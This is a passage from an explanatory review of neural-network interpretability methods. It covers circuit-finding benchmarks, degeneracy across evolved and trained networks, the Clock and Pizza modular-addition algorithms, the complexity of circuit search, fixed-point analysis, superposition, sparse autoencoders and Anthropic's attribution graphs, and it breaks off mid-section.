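A low score on a real model shows that the circuit reproduces the model's preference, but not that it is the mechanism the model uses. If either of two parts can supply the answer, a circuit with only one of them may score well and still omit half the mechanism, depending on what the researchers put in place of the missing part. Replacing connections in turn gave the best score on GPT-2, but the researchers had no known circuit to check the result against, so they could not tell whether the method had made the same mistakes as on the planted circuit.

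Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of finding a particular variable inside a model. For addition, they hypothesized that a model tracks whether to carry a one. To test this, they copied the supposed carry signal from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into the model's calculation of 17 + 25. If the signal is the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The best method was distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the activity that make such swaps work. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to look for meaningful features, re-express activity as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. They did no better than the model's individual neurons. The comparison somewhat favours alignment search, because it learns its directions from examples of the kind of swap it is tested on. The sparse autoencoders were trained without information about the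 task, although the researchers did use examples to choose among their features.

The carry signal was a hypothesis, not something anyone had planted, so if a method fails to find it, the method may be poor or the model may add in some other way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on the same benchmark, describes substantial improvements from methods that transform the activity in more flexible, nonlinear ways. Combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects also helped find circuits. More flexible methods need careful checking, because a powerful enough transformation could do part of the calculation itself, and a researcher might then credit the language model with it.

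*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* raises a broader objection to planted answers. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when they relied on what they knew. They also tend to plant simple mechanisms they already understand, so they don't learn whether a method can reveal one nobody has thought of. The paper recommends testing methods on ordinary trained networks instead. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then design a new experiment that could prove it wrong. Beer did this when he predicted that his agent would catch certain very wide objects. This approach is slower than scoring a method against a list of connections, and it tests the method and the researcher together, but it can be used on a model of any size.

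### Which failures recur?

The most persistent problem is that methods examine parts separately even when the parts' effects depend on one another. Single lesions missed the interneurons behind the foraging agent's memory, and transfer entropy does not detect the influence of either input to an exclusive-or. Pairwise correlations did not reveal how strongly the chip's transistors were coordinated. These systems have little else in common, so there is no reason to expect language models to be exempt.

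Activity can also correlate with something that the network does not compute. The activity of the chip's transistors correlated with the brightness of a screen they did not control, and the command neuron's activity with a location that the agent could not sense. In both cases the correlation came from the surroundings rather than the mechanism, and changing the surroundings was the way to discover this. The reverse error is to overlook a signal because it is weak, which happened with the trained networks and probably with the chip.

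Other failures each seem specific to one system. Lesions produced "*Donkey Kong* transistors" because the chip's hardware was built to run any program. The many false alarms in the sound-localising brains are partly due to recordings of only 15 transitions. Attribution patching did badly on Gupta and colleagues' models, which had unusually small gradients, but in tests by Mueller and colleagues it had the best score or tied for it on four of the five tasks they gave Llama.

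## Do networks that behave alike work alike?

Even a perfect method explains only the network that a researcher applies it to. Whether the explanation carries over to another network with the same behaviour depends on how many mechanisms can produce that behaviour, and even the one-neuron memory has a rival. Take two neurons with time constants of 1 and biases of 4. Neither connects to itself, but each inhibits the other with a strength of −8:

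$$\frac{ds_1}{dt} = -s_1 - 8\,\sigma(s_2+4), \qquad \frac{ds_2}{dt} = -s_2 - 8\,\sigma(s_1+4)$$

When neuron 1 is active, it silences neuron 2, which then can't inhibit neuron 1. The pair therefore has two stable states, with either neuron on and the other off, and a strong input to neuron 1 can switch the pair in either direction. The dynamics are much like those of the one-neuron memory, with outputs of about 0.98 and 0.02 and an unstable equilibrium between the two states. But neither neuron has a self-connection, which a researcher who had studied only the single neuron might expect such a memory to need.

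Researchers can compare networks by what they do, the steps they follow, how their states change, or how their neurons connect. Two networks may match in one respect and differ in another.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

An average score is a poor guide to whether two networks behave alike. Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer (*May We Have Your Attention*) evolved agents to catch two circles that fall at different speeds. The agent must work out which circle will land first, catch it, and then reach the other, which may be out of sight by then. They ran evolution 16 times for each number of interneurons. They expected small networks to fail because the task seemed to need both memory and selective attention, and earlier work had suggested that ten interneurons would be ideal. Agents with two interneurons did worse on average, but the best of them performed about as well as the best agents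 with ten.

This made sense only after they analysed the task itself. They sorted 100,000 random trials by what each required of the agent. The groups overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of trial | What happens | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The nearer circle lands first, and the other is then in view | 31% |
| Delayed decision | The circle that starts further away lands first | 48% |
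| Object permanence | The second circle is out of view when the first lands | 39% |
| Overlap | The circles cross or overlap, so the rays can't separate them | 58.6% |
| Unseen passing | One circle overtakes the other while the agent can't see both | 0.099% |

An agent can often pass the trials that seem to require memory without using any. If it keeps moving in the same direction after its first catch, it will find the second circle in 78% of the object-permanence trials. One agent with four interneurons appeared to work this way. It caught both circles in 97% of the trials where this strategy works, but in only 46% of those where it had to turn back. Someone who assumed that the task required memory might have searched this agent's network for a memory it didn't need.

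The better agents had different blind spots.

| Agent | Both circles caught, all trials | Both circles caught, unseen passing |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, 10 interneurons | 99% | 20% |
| Best agent with 2 interneurons | 97% | 68% |
| An agent with 4 interneurons | 92% | 89% |

When the best agent couldn't keep both circles in view, it seemed to follow the closer one, which is the right choice except in unseen passing. The agent with four interneurons handled unseen passing well but did worst when the first circle started directly overhead and both circles drifted the same way.

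Goldenberg and colleagues estimate that a whole run of evolution included at most about 305 different trials, so most runs would never contain an unseen pass. When they added a single unseen pass early in evolution, average performance on such trials rose, although they had time for only four such runs per network size. Two language models with the same benchmark score could likewise differ on inputs that the benchmark leaves out.

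### What good walkers share

Beer analysed one circle-catcher in depth and left open how typical it was. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) had already studied whole populations of simpler networks. They evolved central pattern generators (CPGs), neural circuits that produce a rhythm such as that of walking, with three, four or five neurons, and looked for general principles behind the ones that produced good walking.

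The connections and parameters varied considerably between circuits. Even so, the ten best circuits of each size could be described in terms of dynamical modules, which are groups of neurons that switch together from one nearly steady state to another while the input from the rest of the circuit stays roughly constant. Each module could settle in more than one state, like the one-neuron memory.

The rhythm came from modules that repeatedly switched one another on and off. Two suitably connected memory neurons could do this. Neuron A switches B on, and B then switches A off. Without A's support, B switches off too, which frees A to switch on again. In the evolved circuits, the chain of switches also led back to its start, although the chains and their members differed from circuit to circuit.

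Many modules consisted of a single neuron, and some of these had a clear function. In other circuits the modules changed during a cycle, so a neuron could switch with one group early in the cycle and with a different group later. A fixed list of parts and their functions would not describe such a circuit accurately. Larger circuits walked better, but Beer, Chiel and Gallagher saw no compelling reason to expect circuits to divide into functional parts as they gain interneurons, unless something other than performance favours it.

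One explanation for why networks can share principles but differ in wiring is degeneracy, which means that many different causes have the same effect. Many sets of parameters produce similar dynamics, many dynamics produce similar movements, and many movements earn similar scores. The one-neuron memory shows how different parameters can produce similar dynamics. If its self-connection is changed from 8 to 6 and its bias from −4 to −3, it still has two stable states, but the input needed to switch it falls from about 1.07 to about 0.42.

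The shared principles may not extend beyond these conditions. All the circuits controlled the same kind of simulated body, and that body's mechanics were essential for relating neural activity to movement. Other tasks may also allow more varied solutions. Among the agents that compared the sizes of two objects, for example, some relied on their bodies far more than others.

### Shared dynamics in trained networks

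Gradient descent can produce the same combination. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks with four designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The tasks were to remember the last value received on each of three inputs, to produce a wave at a requested frequency, and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

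They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by finding a linear transformation that lined up the activity of two networks given the same inputs, then measuring how well the aligned activity correlated. The results grouped the networks by design and activation function, even though all the networks performed their task well. On the adding task, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than a trained one with a different activation function. The measure was therefore more sensitive to the networks' design and activation function than to what they had learned.

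They then looked for fixed points, or equilibria. On the memory task, the networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable points between them. The one-neuron memory helps to explain this arrangement. It has two stable equilibria and one unstable one, so three separate copies together have $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$. These are arranged like a cube, with eight stable equilibria at the corners, 12 that are unstable in one direction on the edges, six unstable in two directions on the faces and one unstable in all three at the centre. The trained networks' activity also roughly traced the corners of a cube, and unstable points of all three kinds steered it towards the right corner. Maheswaranathan and colleagues mapped which points led to which, and the maps were very similar across all the designs.

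The other tasks gave similar but less tidy results. To produce a wave, the networks had a single fixed point for each frequency, and their activity circled it at about the requested rate. To add up a signal, they used a line of nearly fixed points, and the position along it recorded the running total. The simplest design added the signal along one direction of its activity, while designs with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, spread the adding over many directions. On this task, the arrangement of the fixed points also varied somewhat with the activation function.

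The agreement on the memory task is not very surprising, because a network that has to hold eight combinations for an unpredictable time needs eight distinct, lasting states, and stable fixed points are the simplest way to provide them. The comparison also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those that did not. These were fewer than 10% of the networks on this task, but they were also the ones most likely to work differently. The adding task provides better evidence of a shared strategy because it constrains the mechanism less. On that task, the networks' mechanisms were similar in outline but differed in detail.

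### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers working on modular addition compared networks by their algorithms instead. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so $10 + 3 = 1$ on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On the clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. These angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

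Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and found that very similar networks can use another, the Pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between them. If the two angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

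The midpoint between the two numbers on a clock face lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of their angles, so the line is enough to identify the answer. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling this gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Clock algorithm has to multiply parts of one input by parts of the other, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can easily calculate.

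Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for how strongly each algorithm favours an answer $c$ show the difference:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

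Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in Pizza shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on networks that added numbers on a clock of 59 hours. In a network with constant attention, which cannot adjust how much it draws on each input, the strength of the correct answer did depend on $a-b$. These networks use several circles with different spacings. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got only 32.8% of the sums right with that one circle, but 91.4% with three. Extra circles help because numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle usually don't on another. A standard network with learned attention behaved as Clock predicts. Changing a network's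 width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in a circle at all.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single method, rather than different algorithms. They relate this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The exact method works only if the size of the clock has suitable factors, and 59 has none because it is prime. In the approximate version, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its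 circle. Because each circle spaces the numbers differently, the groups from several circles have only the correct answer in common.

This account predicts how many circles a network needs. If their frequencies (the spacings of the numbers) were random, then $m$ of them would be enough on a clock of $n$ hours when

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is the required probability of success and $\delta$ is the required lead of the right answer over every other, as a fraction of the highest possible score. For an even chance of a lead of one tenth, four frequencies are enough when $n$ is 59, and nine when $n$ is 59,000. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. There is an exception. Networks with a single hidden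 layer and no learned arrangement of their inputs use every available frequency, which is 29 for a clock of 59 hours.

The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The shared method explains why a handful of circles is enough. It doesn't predict that, with only one circle, one network will fail on opposite numbers and the other won't, which someone predicting errors would need to know. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

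### Many valid explanations of one network

Comparing two networks' algorithms also assumes that researchers can tell which algorithm each network uses. McCracken and colleagues describe a case where this was in doubt. One group explained how networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list, and another group later gave a different explanation for networks trained under identical conditions.

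In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often a single network can be explained in several ways. They trained networks on simple logic such as exclusive-or, keeping them small enough for an exhaustive search. Several formulas compute exclusive-or. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation should identify which one the network carries out.

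For a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they counted the explanations that perfectly satisfied each of three standard criteria.

| What they looked for | Criterion | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit still computes exclusive-or when everything else is removed | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits | Each neuron's activity divides into "true" and "false" in a way that matches a logic gate | 45,543 |
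| Places where either of two chosen formulas could be running | Changing the supposed intermediate values changes the output as the formula predicts | 159 |

Both formulas passed the third test, a kind of causal test that many researchers regard as strong evidence. In a broader set of networks, the median number of readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. None of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

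These numbers overstate the disagreement in some ways. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation, even when the sets overlap. Exclusive-or also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few ways to rule an explanation out. The circuit criterion is weak, since a circuit that the intact network hardly uses could pass it. But the true numbers are higher, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits and did not consider gates spread over several neurons. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

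They suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each one helps to predict and control the network, or adopt stricter criteria to narrow them to one. For example, an explanation might have to account for all of the network's states and justify everything it leaves out.

Finding the same formula in two networks is weak evidence that they work alike, because each might also pass the test for a different formula. The evidence for the contrast between Clock and Pizza is stronger, because Zhong and colleagues worked out where the two algorithms should give different outputs and then checked.

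### One picture from two kinds of network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs matched on every possible input. Each network draws one picture by taking a point's position and its distance from the centre and returning the point's colour. Each neuron's response across all the points also forms a picture, so a researcher can see everything the neuron does.

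The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. The program then altered the parent networks' weights and sometimes added neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues took a network that drew a skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the same skull.

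The two networks looked very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

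A simpler picture shows how identical outputs can hide such a difference. Suppose brightness depends only on the distance from a vertical line down the middle, and let $x$ be the horizontal position measured from that line. One network calculates $w|x|$. Another handles the two sides separately, with one weight for the left and one for the right. If all the weights are 1, the pictures are identical. Doubling $w$ in the first network brightens both sides, but doubling the left-hand weight in the second brightens only the left. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes more generally that two representations can be equivalent in their outputs and still differ under intervention.

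Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do what one part could do for both sides, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others. They considered whether the order was hidden in combinations of neurons, but recombining the neurons' activity and varying many weights together did not reveal it. They found the same contrast for two other pictures and for trained networks with a more common activation function.

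The comparison does not show that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent, because the two searches differed in several ways. Picbreeder's visitors had no target and followed whatever interested them, while gradient descent had to copy a finished skull. The evolved network grew from a smaller one, while the trained network had its full size from the start. The visitors may also have favoured tidy networks without knowing it, since a picture whose offspring are all shapeless blobs gives a breeder little to choose from. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed goal to produce the same disorder, and think that gradient descent without such a goal might avoid it. If they are right, Beer's circle-catcher, which evolved towards a fixed score, has more in common with the trained skull than with the evolved one.

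It is also uncertain whether the result applies to large models. The trained network was trained on one image of a skull, whereas a language model is trained on a huge number of examples, which might reward it for reusing the same mechanism. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as showing a sign of the problem. In all three trials of each question, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Separate mechanisms for adding different things could cause this error, but so could a single mechanism that some words disrupt. Kumar and colleagues accept that such signs may vanish in larger models but argue that the disorder could remain underneath. If so, only work on the models' internal states could settle the question.

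### Which level tends to be shared?

Of the four levels, wiring is the least likely to be shared. Good walkers had different connections, and networks with identical outputs differed in what each neuron did. Dynamics are the best candidate for being shared, if the description is coarse enough to ignore the exact shape of the activity. But the evidence comes from small recurrent networks and tasks that leave limited room for alternatives. Algorithms fall in between, since networks that add numbers in the same general way can differ in the steps that determine their mistakes. Even shared behaviour is safe to assume only for the kinds of input on which someone has compared the networks.

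This ordering makes it harder to learn about language models from evolved agents. Attractors and cycles occur in networks whose states develop over time, while a language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers. The level at which small networks are most alike therefore has the least obvious counterpart in how a language model processes a single word. Claims about that processing have to rest mainly on algorithms, and researchers would need to check them in several models, or at least in several training runs of the same model, before treating them as general.

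## Which methods still work as networks grow?

Researchers need methods that work on one large model before they can compare the algorithms of several. Much of the work on small networks relied on testing every possibility, which soon becomes impossible as networks grow. In a lesion study, for example, a researcher can disable single parts, pairs of parts or every possible set of parts.

| What the researcher disables | Beer's agent (14 neurons) | A network of 100 units | The microprocessor (3,510 transistors) |
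|---|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | 14 | 100 | 3,510 |
| Each pair | 91 | 4,950 | about 6.2 million |
| Every possible set | 16,384 | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{1057}$ |

If each test took a thousandth of a second, testing all the sets in Beer's agent would take 16 seconds, and testing all the pairs on the chip would take less than two hours. Testing all the sets in a network of 100 units would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years. Each extra unit doubles the number of sets, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more units in the same time.

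### Searching for the smallest circuit

Researchers usually want one good set, such as the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, and a clever search might find it much sooner than testing every set would. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the limits of such searches in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, networks that pass activity forward through a series of layers. Transformers contain networks of this type, so the results are also relevant to the search for circuits of neurons in language models.

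One problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that, by itself, gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. With 100 on-off inputs, even checking one proposed circuit by running every input would take about $10^{30}$ runs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can pass all the tests on a researcher's dataset but fail on other inputs.

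Limiting the search to small circuits still leaves too many candidates to check. A network of 10,000 neurons contains about $8 \times 10^{17}$ sets of five, and the proofs make it unlikely that any general method can avoid such rapid growth in search time as networks get larger, even in shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also show that no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is as close to the smallest as the researcher likes. Methods that only have to be right most of the time face similar barriers.

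These are worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, but a fast method could still work well on trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give different results from one another and find circuits that don't behave like the model.

Researchers can also look for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is easier to find. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron that they know it needs. They could list the neurons in any order and remove them from the top. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break a working circuit. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in a network of 1,024 neurons with ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

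Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which did best on Gupta and colleagues' planted circuits, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why ACDC often finds something useful and why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts.

Two other searches remain practical. A computer can quickly find every neuron that responds to one set of inputs and not to another, because it can check the neurons one at a time. But this kind of tuning misled researchers about the microprocessor, so they would still need to test what each neuron does. Researchers can also check whether a behaviour survives every combination of lesions within a small group of neurons. A group of 14 again has 16,384 combinations, however large the network around it.

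### Finding where the state slows down

Dynamical analysis has a similar problem with size. If a researcher tried ten values for each of 100 units, there would be $10^{100}$ states to examine. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced a search that avoids this and made it possible to analyse trained networks with hundreds of units. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the quantity that the search minimises:

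$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the network's state, $x$ is a fixed input, and $F$ is the rule that gives the next state. The difference $F(h,x)-h$ is how far the state moves in one step, so $q$ is half the squared speed of the state. At a fixed point, $q$ is zero. The search starts from a state the network has visited and adjusts it by gradient descent to make $q$ smaller. This is like training, except that the weights stay the same and the state changes.

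The search also finds slow points, where the state nearly stops. These matter because a network that has to hold something for only a limited time doesn't need a permanent state. The one-neuron memory has a slow point when its input is 0.04 above the switching threshold. Its only true equilibrium is then at about 9.1, but $q$ has another local minimum near $s = 2.24$, where it is only 0.0008. The neuron takes 26 time units to switch and spends most of them near this point. A search for only exact equilibria would miss the reason for the delay.

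The researcher then works out what happens to small disturbances near each point, using the Jacobian, a table of how strongly a small change in each unit affects the rate of change of every unit. The memory neuron has only one entry:

$$J = -1 + 8\,\sigma'(s-4)$$

At $s = 4$ this is 1, so a disturbance grows and the equilibrium is unstable. At $s = 0.17$ it is about −0.83, so a disturbance dies away. A network of 500 units has a table of 250,000 entries, but a computer can quickly find the directions in which disturbances grow, shrink or persist. In networks trained on simple tasks, only a few of these directions usually matter.

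This approximation can fail where a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. At the memory neuron's threshold, for example, $J$ is zero at $s = 2.24$, and the neuron's behaviour depends on the squared term that the approximation leaves out. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes such points as a potential problem that has not been a major one in practice.

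*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied the method to recurrent networks that had learned to judge whether written reviews were favourable. Across several designs and datasets, the networks used a line of nearly fixed points, much like the networks that added up a noisy signal. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied the same task and started its search for such points from 10,000 states that the networks had passed through while processing reviews. This keeps the search close to states the networks use, but it can miss behaviour that occurs only on unusual text.

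A moving agent is harder to analyse because its actions keep changing its input. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) allowed a trained navigation agent's network to settle by replacing the signal about its latest action with the average of all four possible actions. The network's state still revealed the agent's position for about 25 steps. Accuracy then began to fall, a sign that the network was moving towards fixed points irrelevant to the task. Like Beer when he held objects still, the researchers had to create an artificial situation and judge how much of the result applied to normal behaviour.

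The method is still in use. *JEDI* (2026) presents a way to infer a network's dynamics from recordings of its activity. The paper first tests it on a trained recurrent network whose fixed points can be found directly, then applies it to recordings from motor cortex.

A transformer has no obvious equivalent of $F(h,x) = h$, because each layer has its own weights and processing stops after the last one, whether or not the activity has settled. The Jacobian is easier to apply to transformers, because researchers can measure how a small change in one layer affects a later layer without assuming that the activity settles.

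### A toy model's prediction about features

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) say that what researchers learn from toy models may transfer to the largest ones if similar features and circuits recur across models. Superposition is a good test of this, because researchers worked out a prediction in tiny networks and then checked whether it held in language models.

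Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) built the small networks for *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each network squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer neurons and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The weights $W$ determine how the features share neurons, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error, giving more weight to the more important features.

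A single neuron with two features, A and B, shows what the network has to trade off. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. Losing A costs 1 and losing B costs $k$. If the neuron stores only A, the network loses B whenever B is present, at an average cost of $kp$. Alternatively, A can push the neuron up and B can push it down. The network can then read either feature when it occurs alone, but they cancel when they occur together, at an average cost of $(1+k)p^2$. Sharing is cheaper when

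$$p < \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the features are equally important, they should share the neuron when each is present less than half the time. If B is only a tenth as important as A, they should share it only when $p$ is below about 9%. Common and important features should therefore tend to get neurons of their own, while rarer ones share. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold, and Elhage, Olah and colleagues investigated such changes in their experiments. They also showed that a network could calculate with features in superposition, for example by computing their absolute values.

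In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes for more than 100 features, limiting each probe to a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, the feature may have its own neuron. If the probe needs several neurons that also respond to unrelated things, the feature is probably in superposition.

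Many neurons in the models' early layers responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases, and the models represented compound terms such as "social security" by combining these neurons. Broader features, such as whether a text was Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. The weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers used much more superposition than the rest. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features split into finer ones, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

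This supports the toy model's general prediction, but it doesn't show that any neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that seems to detect politicians might respond to all political text, and the researchers could discover this with the probe only if they had included political text that wasn't about politicians. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclusively show that a neuron responds to only one feature.

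### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Sparse autoencoders do this with a second network, which rewrites the activity $x$ as a list of features $f$. A common version minimises

$$\lVert x - W_d f\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where $W_d$ turns the features back into activity. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two.

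Such methods have produced many features that people can recognise. The best known is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers strengthened it in a version of Anthropic's language model called "Golden Gate Claude", which then kept mentioning the bridge. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic write in *Circuit Tracing* that these features often correspond to concepts that people understand, but that the methods are still imperfect.

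The penalty can change what the autoencoder finds, which is one reason for caution. Suppose a network represents two properties in perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, and they often occur together. When both occur, two features give a penalty of $2\lambda$, but one feature for the combination gives only about $1.41\lambda$ and reconstructs the activity equally well. The autoencoder may therefore learn a combined feature even if the network uses the two properties separately.

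The weak results of sparse autoencoders in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark suggest that a feature can also be easy to name without being the unit the model uses to calculate.

### Attribution graphs

To study how features interact, Ameisen and colleagues used the cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point in a model, whereas a cross-layer transcoder learns to imitate the calculations of the model's multilayer perceptrons. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues substituted these features for the original neurons to produce a replacement model that is easier to read.

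They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt they studied. The graph connects the words of the prompt to features, features to one another, and features to the next word. The strength of a connection is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight between the two. For example, when the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promoted D, A and G.

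On sums such as 36 + 59, some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the answer. Others worked like entries in a table, promoting answers ending in 5 when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together, these features narrowed the answer to 95 without forming a single step-by-step procedure. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers had found evidence of a Clock-like method for addition, and think it could be another view of the same mechanism.

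Ameisen and colleagues report how closely the largest transcoder for each model reproduced its calculations.

| | A small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of a test set. The set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the easiest cases, so the 50% figure can't be applied to ordinary text.

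To study a single prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the outputs match exactly. The size of these corrections indicates how much the replacement misses. In one representative graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the most important nodes, and corrections supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through a correction.

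Even the 61% is incomplete, because the method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to. The graph therefore shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. In the acronym example, "National" appeared to matter very little, perhaps because it mainly influenced the model's attention.

The transcoder can also simplify a mechanism that the original model uses. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, one graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder combined the repeated Copenhagen features into a single early step. This made the graph easier to read, but if the features also reinforce each other across layers in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

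Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku in nine case studies. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that one of them found similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Neuronpedia later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations.

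### A small space with a large effect

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The researchers looked for internal states with a similar role in language models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

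They used the Jacobian to find directions in the model's activity that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

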